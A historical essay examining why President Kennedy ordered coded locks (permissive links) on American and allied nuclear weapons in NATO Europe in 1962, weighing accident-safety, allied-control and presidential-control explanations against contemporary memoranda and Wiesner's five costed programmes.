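This broad usage lets historians cite the same document for opposite conclusions. The engineers recommended serious consideration of coded controls for all weapons on alert or deployed with non-American forces. Historians who favor the safety explanation can cite the report's title and its statement that measures against deliberate acts would generally help against accidental ones too, while those who favor the allied-control explanation can cite the words about non-American forces. If use control is treated as separate from accident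 prevention, the recommendation is mostly about use control. The engineers put it under deliberate acts, and their recommendations on malfunctions and fire do not mention a coded lock.

The engineers wrote that the recognition of deliberate acts as a hazard had changed considerably "during the past year". They gave the growing number of weapons on alert as the reason, but the NATO inspection and the Pentagon studies that followed also took place that year. Their report is therefore good evidence of how specialists classified the lock in late 1961, but weak evidence that they would have pressed for it without the political argument over custody.

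### Stern's interlock

Marvin Stern, a Pentagon official responsible for research on strategic weapons, had put accidents first in that argument. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* is a note-taker's record of a 1961 briefing for Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state. Stern told Acheson that six months of study had convinced him there was a serious danger of a nuclear accident, and he listed cases.

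In the most recent case, a B-52 bomber had broken up over North Carolina four weeks earlier. In a storage depot, Stern himself had found a weapon with at least one safety device in the armed position. Troops had accidentally launched a Nike Hercules missile with a conventional warhead from a battery where half the missiles had nuclear warheads. A Matador, an early cruise missile, had also launched by accident, and all its safety devices had moved to the armed position, but it carried a training warhead. At a depot in Seneca, New York, a serviceman had screwed together two parts of a warhead and closed all its circuits. Stern attributed failures of this last kind to "idiots and super patriots".

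Stern also described how an accident could start a war. Lincoln Air Force Base in Nebraska was forty miles from Omaha, where the Strategic Air Command had its headquarters. If a weapon went off by accident near the headquarters, a bomber commander on alert at Lincoln might see the mushroom cloud and conclude that the Soviet Union had attacked. Stern therefore saw preventing accidents and preventing unauthorized firing as partly the same task.

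Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, raised the question of allied custody. He described an alert base much like the one in Agnew's story, where one American serviceman had custody of the bombs on two F-84F fighter-bombers. Stern replied that a device he called an "interlock-permissive link" could help in NATO too, but said it had grown out of concern about command and control in the United States. This fits poorly with the safety explanation, because Stern was the official who cared most about accidents and he did not give them as the device's origin.

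In early 1961, some of those present would have given allies a share of control, though others preferred that only Americans hold the codes. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, suggested giving the host country its own code, so that authorizing an attack would take two codes. Henry Owen, a State Department planner, heard that a lock could require signals from NATO's Supreme Commander, the United States and the host country.

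A month later, on 22 March, Stern sent Gilpatric a memorandum proposing interlocks for the weapons available to NATO's strike forces. The memorandum is missing from the State Department's file copy, but *Atomic Stockpiles* (Pender 1961), an analysis by John Pender, one of the department's lawyers, gives its main points. Stern acknowledged that no accident had yet caused a nuclear explosion, but he saw a "finite probability" of one despite all the existing safety devices. An interlock would keep the weapon unable to fire until someone with the "key" made it ready, which would take only a moment.

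Stern considered a mechanical version, which was available or almost available, and an electronic one, which was some years away. Pender worked out what each would do.

| Danger | Mechanical interlock | Electronic interlock |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental detonation | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Allied troops seize a weapon and fire it | Prevents or greatly reduces it | Prevents it |
| An American commander fires too early | Little help | Prevents it |
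| The order to fire comes too late | Little help | Some help, if arming the warhead also alerts the launch officer |

Stern thought an interlock would also help satisfy the law on custody. Pender doubted it, because people could still take a locked weapon even if they couldn't use it. However, the lock would remove their main reason for taking it.

Stern was probably sincere in citing accident risk as a justification. He had spent months collecting cases, most of them from American forces. Pender added a diplomatic reason to care about accidents. Italian negotiators had repeatedly asked about the safety of the warheads, and he thought one accidental detonation could end the programme of stockpiling them in allied countries. But his analysis also shows that the device was attractive for other purposes. An official could read Stern's memorandum and support the mechanical interlock without caring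 much about accidents, because the interlock also dealt with seizure by an ally and was ready sooner. The Joint Chiefs saw no need for either version.

### Which accidents a coded lock could stop

A coded lock is most useful against accidents that can send an arming signal along the normal path. The Matador is the clearest case. An accidental launch is a real flight, so a motion sensor lets arming proceed. A lock inside the warhead would still have prevented arming, because nobody had entered a code. The missile would have taken off anyway, and its explosive might still have gone off where it came down.

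A lock also helps when someone connects the wrong cable or operates the wrong switch. Its open contacts stop the unwanted current, provided the current enters the circuit ahead of them. A serviceman who, like the one at Seneca, wrongly joined two parts of a warhead would have had one more barrier between his mistake and the detonators.

The lock cannot stop heat or impact from setting off a weapon's chemical explosive. In one accident on Sandia's list, at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico in May 1957, a crew member of a B-36 bomber touched an exposed release cable, the bomb fell, and its explosive detonated without an arming signal. Such an accident does not cause a nuclear explosion if the weapon is "one-point safe", meaning that its explosive does not produce a significant nuclear yield if it starts to detonate at a single point. Some designs achieved this with a mechanical device that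 kept the core from working until the weapon was armed. The engineers noted that blocking the electrical arming of such a weapon was not enough, because an accident might also move the mechanical device.

Fire and crushing are harder to judge. An open switch protects the detonators only if current must pass through it to reach them. A crash can press a battery wire against a wire on the far side of the switch, and a fire can burn away the insulation between them. Either way, current can bypass the lock. For severe accidents that combine shock, crushing and fire, Sandia's engineers therefore expected two other approaches to work better than a series of isolating switches. One was to prevent the weapon from generating the kind of energy its critical parts needed. The other was to use components that disabled themselves in abnormal conditions and drained any stored energy.

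A calculation with invented numbers shows why more switches may not help. Suppose three independent switches separate the battery from the detonators, and each closes wrongly in one accident out of 100. All three then close in one accident out of a million. Adding an equally reliable, independent coded lock as a fourth switch lowers this to one in 100 million. Now suppose one accident in 10,000 crushes the weapon so badly that current bypasses every switch. The risk is then about one in 10,000, with or without the lock.

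The real position was somewhat better than this, because low-voltage power that got around a lock still had to reach a converter or another source of high voltage that had survived the accident. But the coded lock needed a cable running from the outside of the weapon. Sandia's engineers warned that each circuit entering a weapon for monitoring was a possible path for unwanted signals, and the same reasoning applies to the lock's cable. The lock also gave no protection once a crew had entered the code.

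So the engineers' claim holds up well for accidental launches and handling mistakes, but poorly for severe crashes and fires. This fits Stevens's recollection that Sandia kept the hardware for use control separate from that for accident safety.

### From the laboratory to the budget

Safety research explains why Sandia had a coded switch to offer in 1960, but not why the government paid to put one in thousands of weapons. Engineers had been proposing safety improvements for years but had received little money for them. In the late 1950s Sandia redesigned the bombers' arming controls because it was too easy to arm a bomb by mistake, but the armed services at first declined to pay. In 1959 Carl Carlson, a Sandia engineer, suggested a locked cap over the connector that carried signals into a warhead. The Atomic Energy Commission's designers never used it widely, though the Army fitted such caps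 to the Honest John and Nike Hercules in the early 1960s.

Coded locks gained high-level support only after the Joint Committee's inspection. The timing suggests that the inspection prompted this support but doesn't prove it, because the bomber accident in North Carolina happened and a new president took office within the same few months. Officials also may have been unable to act on Iklé's proposal sooner because nobody had yet built a suitable lock.

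The choice of weapons counts more heavily against accident prevention as the main motive. Sandia had recommended coded controls for all weapons on alert, and most of the accidents on its list involved American bombers that crashed, burned or accidentally dropped a weapon. Officials who mainly wanted to prevent accidents would have had good reason to start with the Strategic Air Command, but Kennedy's order covered NATO weapons instead.

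The officials closest to the decision also spoke more about unauthorized use than about accidents. In August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy asked for urgent attention to stronger control over nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. On 31 October, Secretary of State Dean Rusk sent him a report on the safeguards there. According to a summary by OpEdNews, the report noted that permissive links would strengthen controls against unauthorized use, and that the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission needed to give them priority.

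The other half of the safety explanation, the danger from an unbalanced or mistaken individual, is more convincing. "Unauthorized use" includes use by a psychotic pilot as well as by a disloyal ally, and officials did mention psychotic individuals. Safety also gives a reason to start with NATO. On an American bomber, a second crew member had to confirm the release of a bomb, but the pilot of a single-seat fighter-bomber was alone once he took off. The two-man rule forbade anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon, and Sandia's engineers suggested in 1961 that a coded control might restore the rule's intent in a system that one person operated. This argument works for the F-84F and the F-100, but less well for the missiles in NATO commands, which took a whole crew to fire and which Kennedy's order also covered.

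## The case that the locks were meant to restrain American commanders

In January 1961, the month Kennedy took office, McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate American commander who met a large Russian attack and could not reach the president "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Richard Rhodes, a historian of nuclear weapons, quotes the warning in *The General and World War III* (1995). On the presidential-control explanation, the coded locks were meant to prevent this. A lock would stop even an officer who disobeyed an order not to fire, provided he didn't have the code.

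Peter Feaver, whose earlier study with Stein traced the locks to the inspection of NATO bases, supplies the theory behind this explanation in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). The book follows American custody policy from 1945 and treats it as a problem of civilian control over the military. Civilian leaders can delegate by giving officers the weapons and the authority in advance and trusting them to act as the president would wish. Or they can assert control by keeping the decision themselves and using rules, custody or devices to stop officers from acting alone. Assertive control reduces the risk of unwanted use, but delegation makes the weapons more likely to fire when needed.

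Political scientists now apply the same distinction to other countries. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3*, an essay on nuclear command, control and communications, notes that some states cannot risk their nuclear forces failing when they most need them. Their leaders may therefore keep tight control in peacetime and loosen it as a crisis develops.

A coded lock is a tool of assertive control. There is plenty of evidence that presidents delegated a great deal of authority in the 1950s, but less that Kennedy's officials wanted the lock to take some of it back. What evidence there is of that motive concerns Europe more than the bomber force.

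### The authority that commanders already held

In *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961), the White House aide Samuel Belk recounted how the armed forces had acquired nuclear weapons. According to Belk, Eisenhower issued a directive in April 1956 under which the whole stockpile would pass automatically to military units in an emergency. An agreement that June let military officers serve as the Atomic Energy Commission's custodians and load complete weapons into aircraft. Belk remarked that the transfer policy made it more important than ever to define when the country would use the weapons.

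The next year General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, wrote to General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command. White told Power he could order a retaliatory attack if "time or circumstances would not permit a decision by the President". The letter covered only retaliation, so *The General and World War III* overstates it by presenting it as permission to start a world war. But Power himself would have had to judge whether an attack had begun and whether he had time to call Washington.

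Some of Power's colleagues doubted his judgment. General Horace Wade, one of his subordinate commanders, later said he used to worry that Power "was not stable" and could, under certain conditions, launch the force. He said this was before "real positive control". Later writers have taken that phrase to mean the coded locks, but the Air Force also used "positive control" for its bombers' "fail safe" procedure. Wade may not have meant the locks, so although his remark is good evidence that a senior officer distrusted Power, it doesn't establish what the locks were for.

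Power also disagreed with Kennedy about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. He told the analyst Daniel Ellsberg that at a meeting in late 1961 he gave Kennedy an estimate at least twice the official one. Kennedy answered that nobody else agreed with him, not even his own chief of staff. In the *Thomas S. Power Oral History Interview* (1964), Power put his figure at 200 to 400 missiles, while Ellsberg remembered the official estimate as 10 to 25. Neither man mentioned locks in this exchange, but it shows why a president might not want this general to decide alone whether the Soviet Union was attacking.

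### Pender's fear and the Joint Chiefs' position

John Pender, the State Department lawyer who analyzed Marvin Stern's proposal for interlocks, stated the same fear about Europe most clearly. In July 1961 he compared the proposal with papers the Joint Chiefs had written nearly two months after it. The Chiefs had concluded that the weapons in Europe were "adequately safe", within the limits of their operational requirements, and that nothing needed to change. They were suspicious of anything that might let someone bypass the chain of command.

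The Chiefs thought that readiness ruled out absolute security, so somebody had to balance military need against trust among the NATO allies, faith in military discipline, American law and international politics. As Pender understood them, they thought that deciding how much each of these should count was mainly a job for the military.

Pender objected to this more than to the balance itself. He thought officers should say what readiness required, other officials should judge the drawbacks in their own fields, and the president should settle disagreements. For example, the Chiefs had cited political grounds for giving certain Turkish forces atomic weapons on alert status, yet nobody had referred the question to the State Department.

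Pender had the same complaint about the Chiefs' premise that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. He wrote that it begged the question and posed "a false issue". Stern had not promised an interlock that would make weapons readier. The choice was how much readiness to give up for how much safety, and pointing out that the two conflict does not settle it.

The tone of the Chiefs' papers disturbed him most. They left him feeling that field units would use their weapons "when and how they see fit". He thought commanders who believed they were under attack would fire almost automatically, without waiting for the president. He cited three passages of the Chiefs' appendix in support.

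Pender had in mind a loyal commander who knows that his communications are poor, thinks an attack has begun, and decides he can't risk waiting. The commander might be wrong about the attack, or he might be right but fire weapons that his superiors would have told him to destroy.

This is an opponent's reading of the Chiefs, whose own papers are not attached to the surviving copy of Pender's memorandum. Pender also had a departmental interest. A year earlier the State Department had cancelled an official's tour of the NATO storage sites because General Norstad objected, as *John Hillar's Trip to Visit NATO Atomic Stockpile Sites* (1960) records, and Pender's main recommendation was that the department insist on a say. *Atomic Stockpiles Memorandum* (2018), a commentary in the online document collection The President and the Bomb, finds that his analysis clearly leans towards presidential authority.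 One passage supports that reading. In it, Pender noted that an electronic interlock would appeal to people worried about civilian control, because the president himself might eventually control the final arming of the weapons. But most of the memorandum is about the State Department's authority.

Norstad shared the State Department's fear. In the autumn of 1961, he told Kennedy that he wanted to avoid giving nuclear weapons to front-line units, which might feel driven to use them before the enemy destroyed or captured them. Secretary of State Rusk reminded Kennedy of this on 31 October in *NATO Nuclear Safeguards* (1961). He also recalled Dean Acheson's argument that without effective safeguards, the United States might be unable to stop a conventional battle from automatically becoming a nuclear war.

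Rusk attached a draft letter for Kennedy to send to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. It included a question about the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon useful only to front-line troops. If Norstad meant to keep nuclear weapons away from those troops, the Davy Crockett had no clear purpose.

### Where the code is kept

Pender expected an electronic interlock to stop an American commander from firing too early, but he expected a mechanical one to be of little help. He did not explain the difference. Presumably he assumed that someone at the base would already know a mechanical lock's combination, while a distant headquarters could operate an electronic lock.

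In practice, where the code is kept matters more than the mechanism, because even a crude lock restrains an American unit if nobody in the unit knows the code. In October 1961, Rusk described the planned device to Kennedy as a combination lock whose combination the custodians would learn only when someone authorized firing.

| Where the code is kept before release | Whom the lock restrains |
|---|---|
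| With the American custodians at the base | Allied crews, and anyone else who seizes the weapon |
| At the American headquarters in Europe | Allied crews, the custodians and American field units |
| Only in Washington | All of these, and the American commander in Europe |

The arrangement Rusk described seems to fit the middle row. American field units were under orders not to fire, or even make final preparations to fire, without specific authority from Norstad, the American commander in chief in Europe, who also held a NATO post. A lock run this way would have enforced Norstad's control over his units, but Kennedy would still have had to rely on Norstad to obey him.

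The armed forces came to hold the unlocking codes fairly widely, though not down to the commanders of individual weapons, so the locks did not give the president a personal veto. The codes that presidents later carried proved their identity to the officers receiving an order and did not unlock weapons. Keeping every unlocking code in Washington could have made the president the only person able to release the weapons, but then a single successful attack on the capital would have left every weapon locked.

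The distinction also matters for Bundy's warning, because a general who retaliates under a letter like White's is using authority he has been given, however unwisely. A lock would not restrain him unless the president also withdrew that authority or kept the code from him.

### How the resistance weakened

All the armed services opposed the locks at first, as did Norstad and Power. A popular explanation is that they later accepted the locks because the device got a friendlier name, but sources disagree about the original one. Stevens says the services replaced "Prescribed" with "Permissive", while Bellovin gives the original name as "Prohibited Action Link". Some accounts use "Proscribed", which may be a mistake for "prescribed", a word that differs by one letter and means nearly the opposite.

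Stevens is the better witness, and "prescribed" fits a switch that closed only when it received a set series of pulses. But if he is right, the change to "permissive" was less of a concession than it sounds, because "prescribed," unlike "prohibited," did not imply a ban.

The dates also show that the word "permissive" cannot have persuaded the Chiefs by itself, because they still opposed the device after the word had come into use. Stern, a civilian, was talking about an "interlock-permissive link" on 21 February 1961, about three months before the Chiefs wrote the papers that Pender criticized. The word may have appeared that early because the services objected to the old name within weeks of Agnew's January memo, or because it came from civilians.

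The argument about dispersal was stronger. Spreading weapons over more bases protects them from a surprise attack but puts more of them within reach of a thief, an ally or a frightened lieutenant. A lock makes it harder for any of these people to use a weapon, so a commander who accepts locks can ask to spread his weapons more widely.

Dispersing weapons can save more of them than the locks disable. Let *s*₁ be the chance that a weapon survives an attack when the force is concentrated, and *s*₂ the chance when it is dispersed. As before, *j* is the chance that the lock jams and *c* the chance that the code does not arrive. On average, a dispersed force with locks has more usable weapons than a concentrated force without them if *s*₂(1 − *j*)(1 − *c*) is greater than *s*₁. If dispersal raised survival from 40 to 70 per cent, for example, jammed locks and missing codes could disable up to about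 43 per cent of the surviving weapons before the advantage disappeared.

But officers most feared many weapons failing at once, a risk that an average doesn't reflect. A jammed lock disables one weapon, while the destruction of a headquarters could leave hundreds without their codes. A commander might reasonably prefer a smaller force he could count on to a larger one that might fail all together. Lemnitzer had a similar worry, that the country could disarm itself.

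The evidence that the dispersal argument changed officers' minds is weak. More than forty years later, Agnew remembered that one Air Force general liked the locks for this reason. The argument also holds only if officers would have had to keep their weapons concentrated without locks. Yet the Kennedy administration sent out warheads for allied forces before any locks were ready, so the promise of locks, rather than the locks themselves, eased dispersal in 1962.

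A better-documented reason is that Kennedy gave an order and the engineers then dealt with some of the objections. On 20 September 1962, two days after he told the Joint Committee about his reservations, Lemnitzer sent Bundy the text of a staff briefing on nuclear problems in Europe, which listed permissive devices first. According to Lemnitzer's *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas* (1962), the Chiefs had followed McNamara's instructions and submitted a schedule on 11 August for the devices' "possible installation". The word "possible" suggests that they still hoped the plan would change.

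The briefing was more positive about the hardware. Two Sandia technicians had joined a military survey of NATO's weapon systems, and as a result the laboratory had developed a new device in six weeks and demonstrated it. The Chiefs had earlier argued about whether to have locks. Now they were pleased that newer devices met more of the military's requirements, and they were helping to set the requirements for the next ones.

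McNamara also ordered a study of communications from each weapon site up to the American headquarters in Europe. The headquarters had instructions to send simulated release messages to the sites, at random and without notice, and to report what went wrong. The study and tests addressed the most serious military objection to the locks, because a locked weapon can't be fired unless its code gets through. They were also useful to officers who disliked the locks, since with poor communications an order to fire might arrive too late even for an unlocked weapon.

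### The objection that allies came first

Bellovin traces the locks to concern about allies, not rogue American troops. Kennedy's order supports him, because it left out the Strategic Air Command, which, Power told Ellsberg, supplied 90 per cent of the Free World's striking power.

The engineers' first efforts support the same conclusion. In the spring of 1962, Sandia was concentrating on a limited, fairly simple device meant mainly to protect the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, according to *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962), an official's account of a visit to the laboratories.

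The best reply is that the American commanders who worried Washington in this debate were in Europe. If Soviet tanks were about to overrun an American artillery battalion in West Germany, its commander would have had to choose between firing his nuclear weapons and losing them, possibly with the telephone lines cut. Kennedy hoped to keep such a war conventional for as long as he could. A bomber squadron in Nebraska did not face the same danger of being overrun. This is a reason to lock American weapons in NATO before those of the Strategic Air Command that does not depend on distrust of any ally.

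Rusk's memorandum supports this reply. Rusk reported that the task force under General Partridge had judged the safeguards on weapons for American forces adequate against accidental detonation and seizure by unfriendly forces, so that judgment does not imply that only the allies were a concern. The task force dealt with unauthorized firing by American units under a separate heading. It cited the standing order to field commanders not to fire without authority, and added that the permissive link would make controls against "such unauthorized use" more effective. This was seven months before Kennedy's order.

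Jerome Wiesner, the science adviser, gave Kennedy similar advice about a week before the order. Among the objectives a lock might serve, he listed control over unauthorized use "by our own or allied military forces" at times of high tension. Kennedy had therefore been given disobedience by American forces as one reason for the locks when he made his decision. We can't infer from the list which objective he cared about most, because Wiesner was setting out what a lock could do and how hard each task would be.

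By August 1963 the Defense Department was also considering the locks for the Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in underground silos in the United States, where no ally could have seized it. The President and the Bomb's *Permissive link for Minuteman* describes a memorandum that put off the decision until a feasibility report was ready. The delay suggests that nobody thought locks for the Minuteman were as urgent as locks for the weapons in Europe.

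Bellovin is probably right that the 1960 inspection of allied bases started the political campaign for locks. Stern, whose proposal grew out of worries about command at home, is a partial exception. By the autumn of 1961, officials also expected the locks to keep American field units in Europe from acting outside their orders, and fairly specific evidence from the time supports this. There is much less evidence for the popular story that Kennedy locked the weapons to keep generals like Power from starting a war. Bundy's warning shows that the fear existed, but the locks of 1962 did not cover the weapons that Power commanded.

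## What President Kennedy ordered in June 1962

Kennedy ordered the coded locks on 6 June 1962 without giving a reason. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), he wrote only that he had examined the problem and decided to buy suitable devices for all nuclear weapons in or bound for NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. But he attached a memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who had given him five programmes to choose from. We can therefore compare the programme Kennedy chose with the one he would probably have chosen under each explanation of the locks.

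### What Wiesner thought the locks could do

Kennedy asked Wiesner about the technical side and the cost of fitting locks to weapons "dispersed overseas", so bombers and missiles based in the United States were outside the review from the start. Wiesner replied on 29 May, after consulting the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department.

Wiesner thought officials could not decide which weapons to lock until they knew what they wanted the locks to achieve. He listed four possible objectives, starting with the technically easiest.

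The easiest task was to stop an individual psychotic. He wrote that existing safeguards already did this at least in part, and that the available locks would add "probably decisive" protection.

Wiesner offered no opinion on whether the locks would meet the legal and political requirements of American control, because he considered the question beyond the scope of his review. This left a large gap in the advice, since the Joint Committee had complained about weak legal custody and Kennedy had wondered whether the arrangements were lawful.

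A harder task was to keep American or allied forces from using the weapons without authorization when tension was high or fighting had begun. Wiesner wrote that the locks "would certainly deter" the forces holding the weapons, but not that they would make unauthorized use impossible. A unit with tools and enough time could probably have bypassed an early lock.

The hardest task was to prevent the use of a weapon that an organized group or a foreign power had seized by force. Wiesner told Kennedy that the available locks could not fully do this. It would take a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and he recommended research on one.

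Wiesner's list does not include accidents. He knew about the danger, because he had heard Marvin Stern's account of nuclear accidents fifteen months earlier, but he may have thought that other devices dealt with it better. He presented the locks to Kennedy purely as a way of controlling people, which is strong evidence that accident prevention was not the main motive by June 1962. The memorandum gives much more support to the other half of the safety explanation, the fear of an unbalanced individual. Wiesner listed protection against such a person first, and he thought the locks would serve that objective better than the others on the list.

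### The hardware and the codes

The Atomic Energy Commission proposed a mix of devices that it could produce on a "crash basis", meaning as fast as possible. Bombs for aircraft and warheads for longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock. Bombs that were hard to modify would instead get, for the time being, a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. The custodians would keep the plugs for those bombs, and for the Honest John, the Nike Hercules and the eight-inch artillery shell, in safes that could self-destruct.

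The Commission had no locking device for the Davy Crockett, the front-line weapon Dean Rusk had asked about the previous autumn, because the weapon was so small and might be sent so far forward. So the American soldiers most likely to fire early, because the enemy was about to overrun them, might have had a weapon that nobody yet knew how to lock.

Officials had asked whether hurriedly built locks would make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner replied that the devices were simple and that people now generally agreed they would not reduce reliability. A locked weapon would be useless if its combination didn't arrive, but he considered this a matter of communications and management. Headquarters could send the combination by any channel that could carry an order to fire. If necessary, it could give the combination to the American custodian in the field beforehand, but the weapon would then be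 as ready to fire, and as loosely controlled, as it had been without a lock.

Kennedy could therefore buy the locks without deciding how strictly to use them. This probably made the decision easier, since he was not yet taking any control away from commanders. It also makes his motive harder to infer, because the same lock could be a firm restraint or almost none, depending on how it was used.

### The five alternatives

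Wiesner believed that his five programmes covered the full range of what was possible in Europe on a crash basis.

| Alternative | Weapons covered | Estimated completion | Total cost | Spending in fiscal year 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Warheads for Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy; bombs for allied aircraft normally on quick reaction alert, four aircraft per squadron | June 1963 | $2.9 million | $2.9 million |
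| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British aircraft and missiles based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million | $7.8 million |
| III | All weapons for allied forces, including the British ones | December 1963 | $10.2 million | $8.7 million |
| IV | All weapons for allied forces, plus weapons for American forces in NATO except those based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million | $10.7 million |
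| V | As IV, plus weapons for American forces based in Britain and for naval attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million | $10.7 million |

Kennedy chose Alternative V.

Each programme included everything in the one above it. Wiesner thought he had covered every possibility, but he offered no programme that would lock American weapons and leave allied ones unlocked. He evidently assumed that allied weapons needed locks and treated locks on American weapons as optional.

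Kennedy could have locked every weapon meant for allied forces by the end of 1963 for $10.2 million. Including the weapons meant for American forces raised the cost by $13.2 million and delayed completion by eight months, so more than half the money was for weapons that no ally was supposed to fire.

The sums were small in absolute terms. If Alternative III covered the roughly 1,580 warheads planned for allied forces by July 1962, it would have cost about $6,500 a warhead. Including American weapons would also have added little to the current budget. Congress would have to commit the whole sum at the start, but the Commission would spend only $2 million more in the first year on Alternative V than on Alternative III. Wiesner described even the largest programme as relatively cheap and told Kennedy that he could decide on policy grounds alone. At that price, a fairly weak reason could have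 been enough to include American forces.

Allied weapons still did not have to wait, despite the later completion date. According to the minutes of the 1 May *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, Kennedy had already directed that the Jupiters come first. Glenn Seaborg, the Commission's chairman, told the committee that bombs for strike aircraft and warheads for two newer missiles, the Sergeant and the Pershing, could follow.

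### What each aim required

Most of the aims that officials had discussed could each have been met without all of Alternative V. The matches below are approximate.

| Aim | Smallest programme that would have served it |
|---|---|
| Keep a coup or mutiny in an allied country from putting the most dangerous weapons to use | I |
| Keep distrusted allied governments from firing any American weapon | II |
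| Comply with the ban on foreign possession | III |
| Keep invaders or a host country's forces from using weapons they capture | IV |
| Restrain American as well as allied units in a European crisis | V |
| Stop an unbalanced individual of any nationality | V, and ideally weapons in the United States too |

If the locks were meant only to control allies, Kennedy should have stopped at one of the first three programmes. Distrust of allies hardly explains even the third, because Britain had tested its own atomic bomb ten years earlier and a lock on American warheads would not have kept a determined British government from using nuclear weapons. The legal ban on foreign possession explains the British locks better, because it made no exception for close allies. But it gave Kennedy no reason to lock weapons that only Americans held.

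A broader version of the explanation is more convincing. *When your security is too secure*, a message posted to a cryptography mailing list in November 2025, argues that senior generals mistook the order for a sign of distrust in the American military. On this account, officials were really worried about the countries that hosted the weapons and about Warsaw Pact troops overrunning the bases. Either worry would justify a lock on an American bomb in West Germany or Italy, but would do little to justify one on an aircraft carrier, where there was no host country and little chance of capture. Wiesner also said that the available locks could not fully meet the objective of keeping captured weapons from being used.

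The fear of an unbalanced individual fits Alternative V, since an American pilot or sergeant could become unbalanced as easily as a Belgian one. The same fear would also have justified locks on weapons in the United States, but Kennedy had not asked Wiesner about those.

The presidential-control explanation also fits, as long as it concerns commanders in Europe. If Kennedy wanted American units there to wait for orders during a crisis, he had to lock their weapons, and only the two largest programmes did that. But if he had been worried mainly about his own commanders, he would probably have asked for at least one option that started with their weapons, and none of the five options did.

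Kennedy chose Alternative V, the largest programme on offer, so he may have wanted more than it included. He thought locking American weapons in Europe was worth another $13.2 million. If Wiesner had shown him a sixth programme that included the Strategic Air Command, he might have chosen it or considered it absurd. The order is good evidence against the claim that he wanted locks only because he distrusted allies, unless he had a separate reason to treat American forces the same way.

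### Why American weapons were included

Officials had such a reason available. Two weeks before Wiesner wrote, the White House and the Joint Committee were arguing about whether American and allied forces in NATO had to have the same weapons. The dispute concerned two-stage weapons, which the administration had decided to keep off all alert aircraft in NATO, including American ones.

At the briefing on 1 May, Roswell Gilpatric said that the United States could not ask the Germans to take over a large part of the front without giving them the weapons that other allies on the same front had. When the discussion turned to the restriction on two-stage weapons, Holifield said that he could not accept parity in NATO's nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy answered that NATO forces with the same missions should have the same kinds of weapons, though he conceded that parity was not an absolute principle.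 Committee members still thought it was a bad idea to apply the restriction to American aircraft, and on 14 May several of them wrote to Kennedy that they disagreed with uniform treatment.

Bundy's argument also applies to locks. Suppose a German and an American squadron fly similar aircraft from neighboring bases against similar targets. Locking only the German bombs would show the German government how far Washington trusts it, whereas American officials could describe locks on all the bombs as a standard safeguard.

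Kennedy's order shows that he expected some trouble of this kind. He told the secretary of defense to draw up a schedule for installing the locks and to consult the secretary of state on "the political problems" of having some weapons assigned to American forces and others to allies. That instruction makes sense if he was worried about how allies would react, but it concerned the schedule for the locks, not which weapons would get them. Even with locks planned for both groups, an ally might ask why its bombs had to be locked a year before American ones.

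The uniformity explanation has two weaknesses. Nobody in the surviving minutes applied the principle to locks, and support for it was limited even for weapons in general. General Lemnitzer, who had helped draft the NATO treaty, told the Joint Committee in September that uniformity had never been a main criterion, and that if it had been, the alliance would have fifteen strategic air forces. Holifield himself said that it would probably be wrong to claim Kennedy's advisers wanted absolute uniformity, but that some of them stressed it too much.

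The other weakness of the uniformity explanation is that it accounts less well for the Navy's carriers. Adding American weapons in Britain and on carriers cost $8.2 million, the largest increase from one programme to the next. Uniformity can explain the weapons in Britain, because British forces there would have locks too. But an allied squadron on land was much more likely to compare itself with the American squadron next door than with one at sea. Officials might still have included the carriers to keep the rule simple, or because naval aircraft shared the strike mission with allied aircraft on land.

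The evidence of real concern about American forces comes from documents that mention the locks directly. Rusk had told Kennedy in *NATO Nuclear Safeguards* that the locks would strengthen controls on American field units. Wiesner's memorandum mentioned unauthorized use by American forces alongside unauthorized use by allied forces. When Wiesner described how the locks would address unauthorized use, he referred to the forces holding the weapons without distinguishing them by nationality.

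The planned handling of the codes also suggests that officials cared about more than appearances. If appearances had been their only concern, they could have left the combination for an American unit's bombs with the unit from the beginning. Wiesner instead assumed that a higher headquarters would normally provide the combination, and that the field would be given it if circumstances demanded. Rusk had described the same arrangement. This evidence isn't conclusive, because officials might have planned one procedure for all forces just for uniformity.

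Concern about American units is the better-supported reason. Uniformity is a plausible second reason, but historians have to infer it from a dispute about something else. The two could easily have worked together, since officials who wanted firmer control over American artillery units in Germany would have found it convenient that the same programme avoided offending the Germans.

### The Joint Committee's protest

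Congress did not push Kennedy towards the largest programme. At the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's September meeting with Lemnitzer, Holifield complained that the orders for the locks "went a little bit further than we had anticipated" (transcript, *Executive Session*, 1962). He meant the locks on American ships and on other weapons that no foreigner could reach.

The committee also objected to the timing. Holifield said its members supported the president's decision to develop and install the locks. But they feared the government would commit to fitting every weapon system before anyone had experience operating the locks, and they told Kennedy this in a letter. By then the administration had asked Congress for $23.3 million, almost exactly the price of Alternative V.

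This protest is evidence of Kennedy's motives because he needed the committee's goodwill. The money had to come through a supplementary appropriation for the Atomic Energy Commission, which the committee oversaw. Alternative III would have given Holifield what he said he wanted at less than half the price. If Kennedy understood that, he must have had a reason for including American weapons other than saving money or satisfying Congress.

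Kennedy may not have understood it. If the Defense Department's historians were right that the committee's 1961 report had asked for locks on all weapons in NATO Europe, he could have believed he was carrying out the committee's recommendation, and the committee had since changed its mind.

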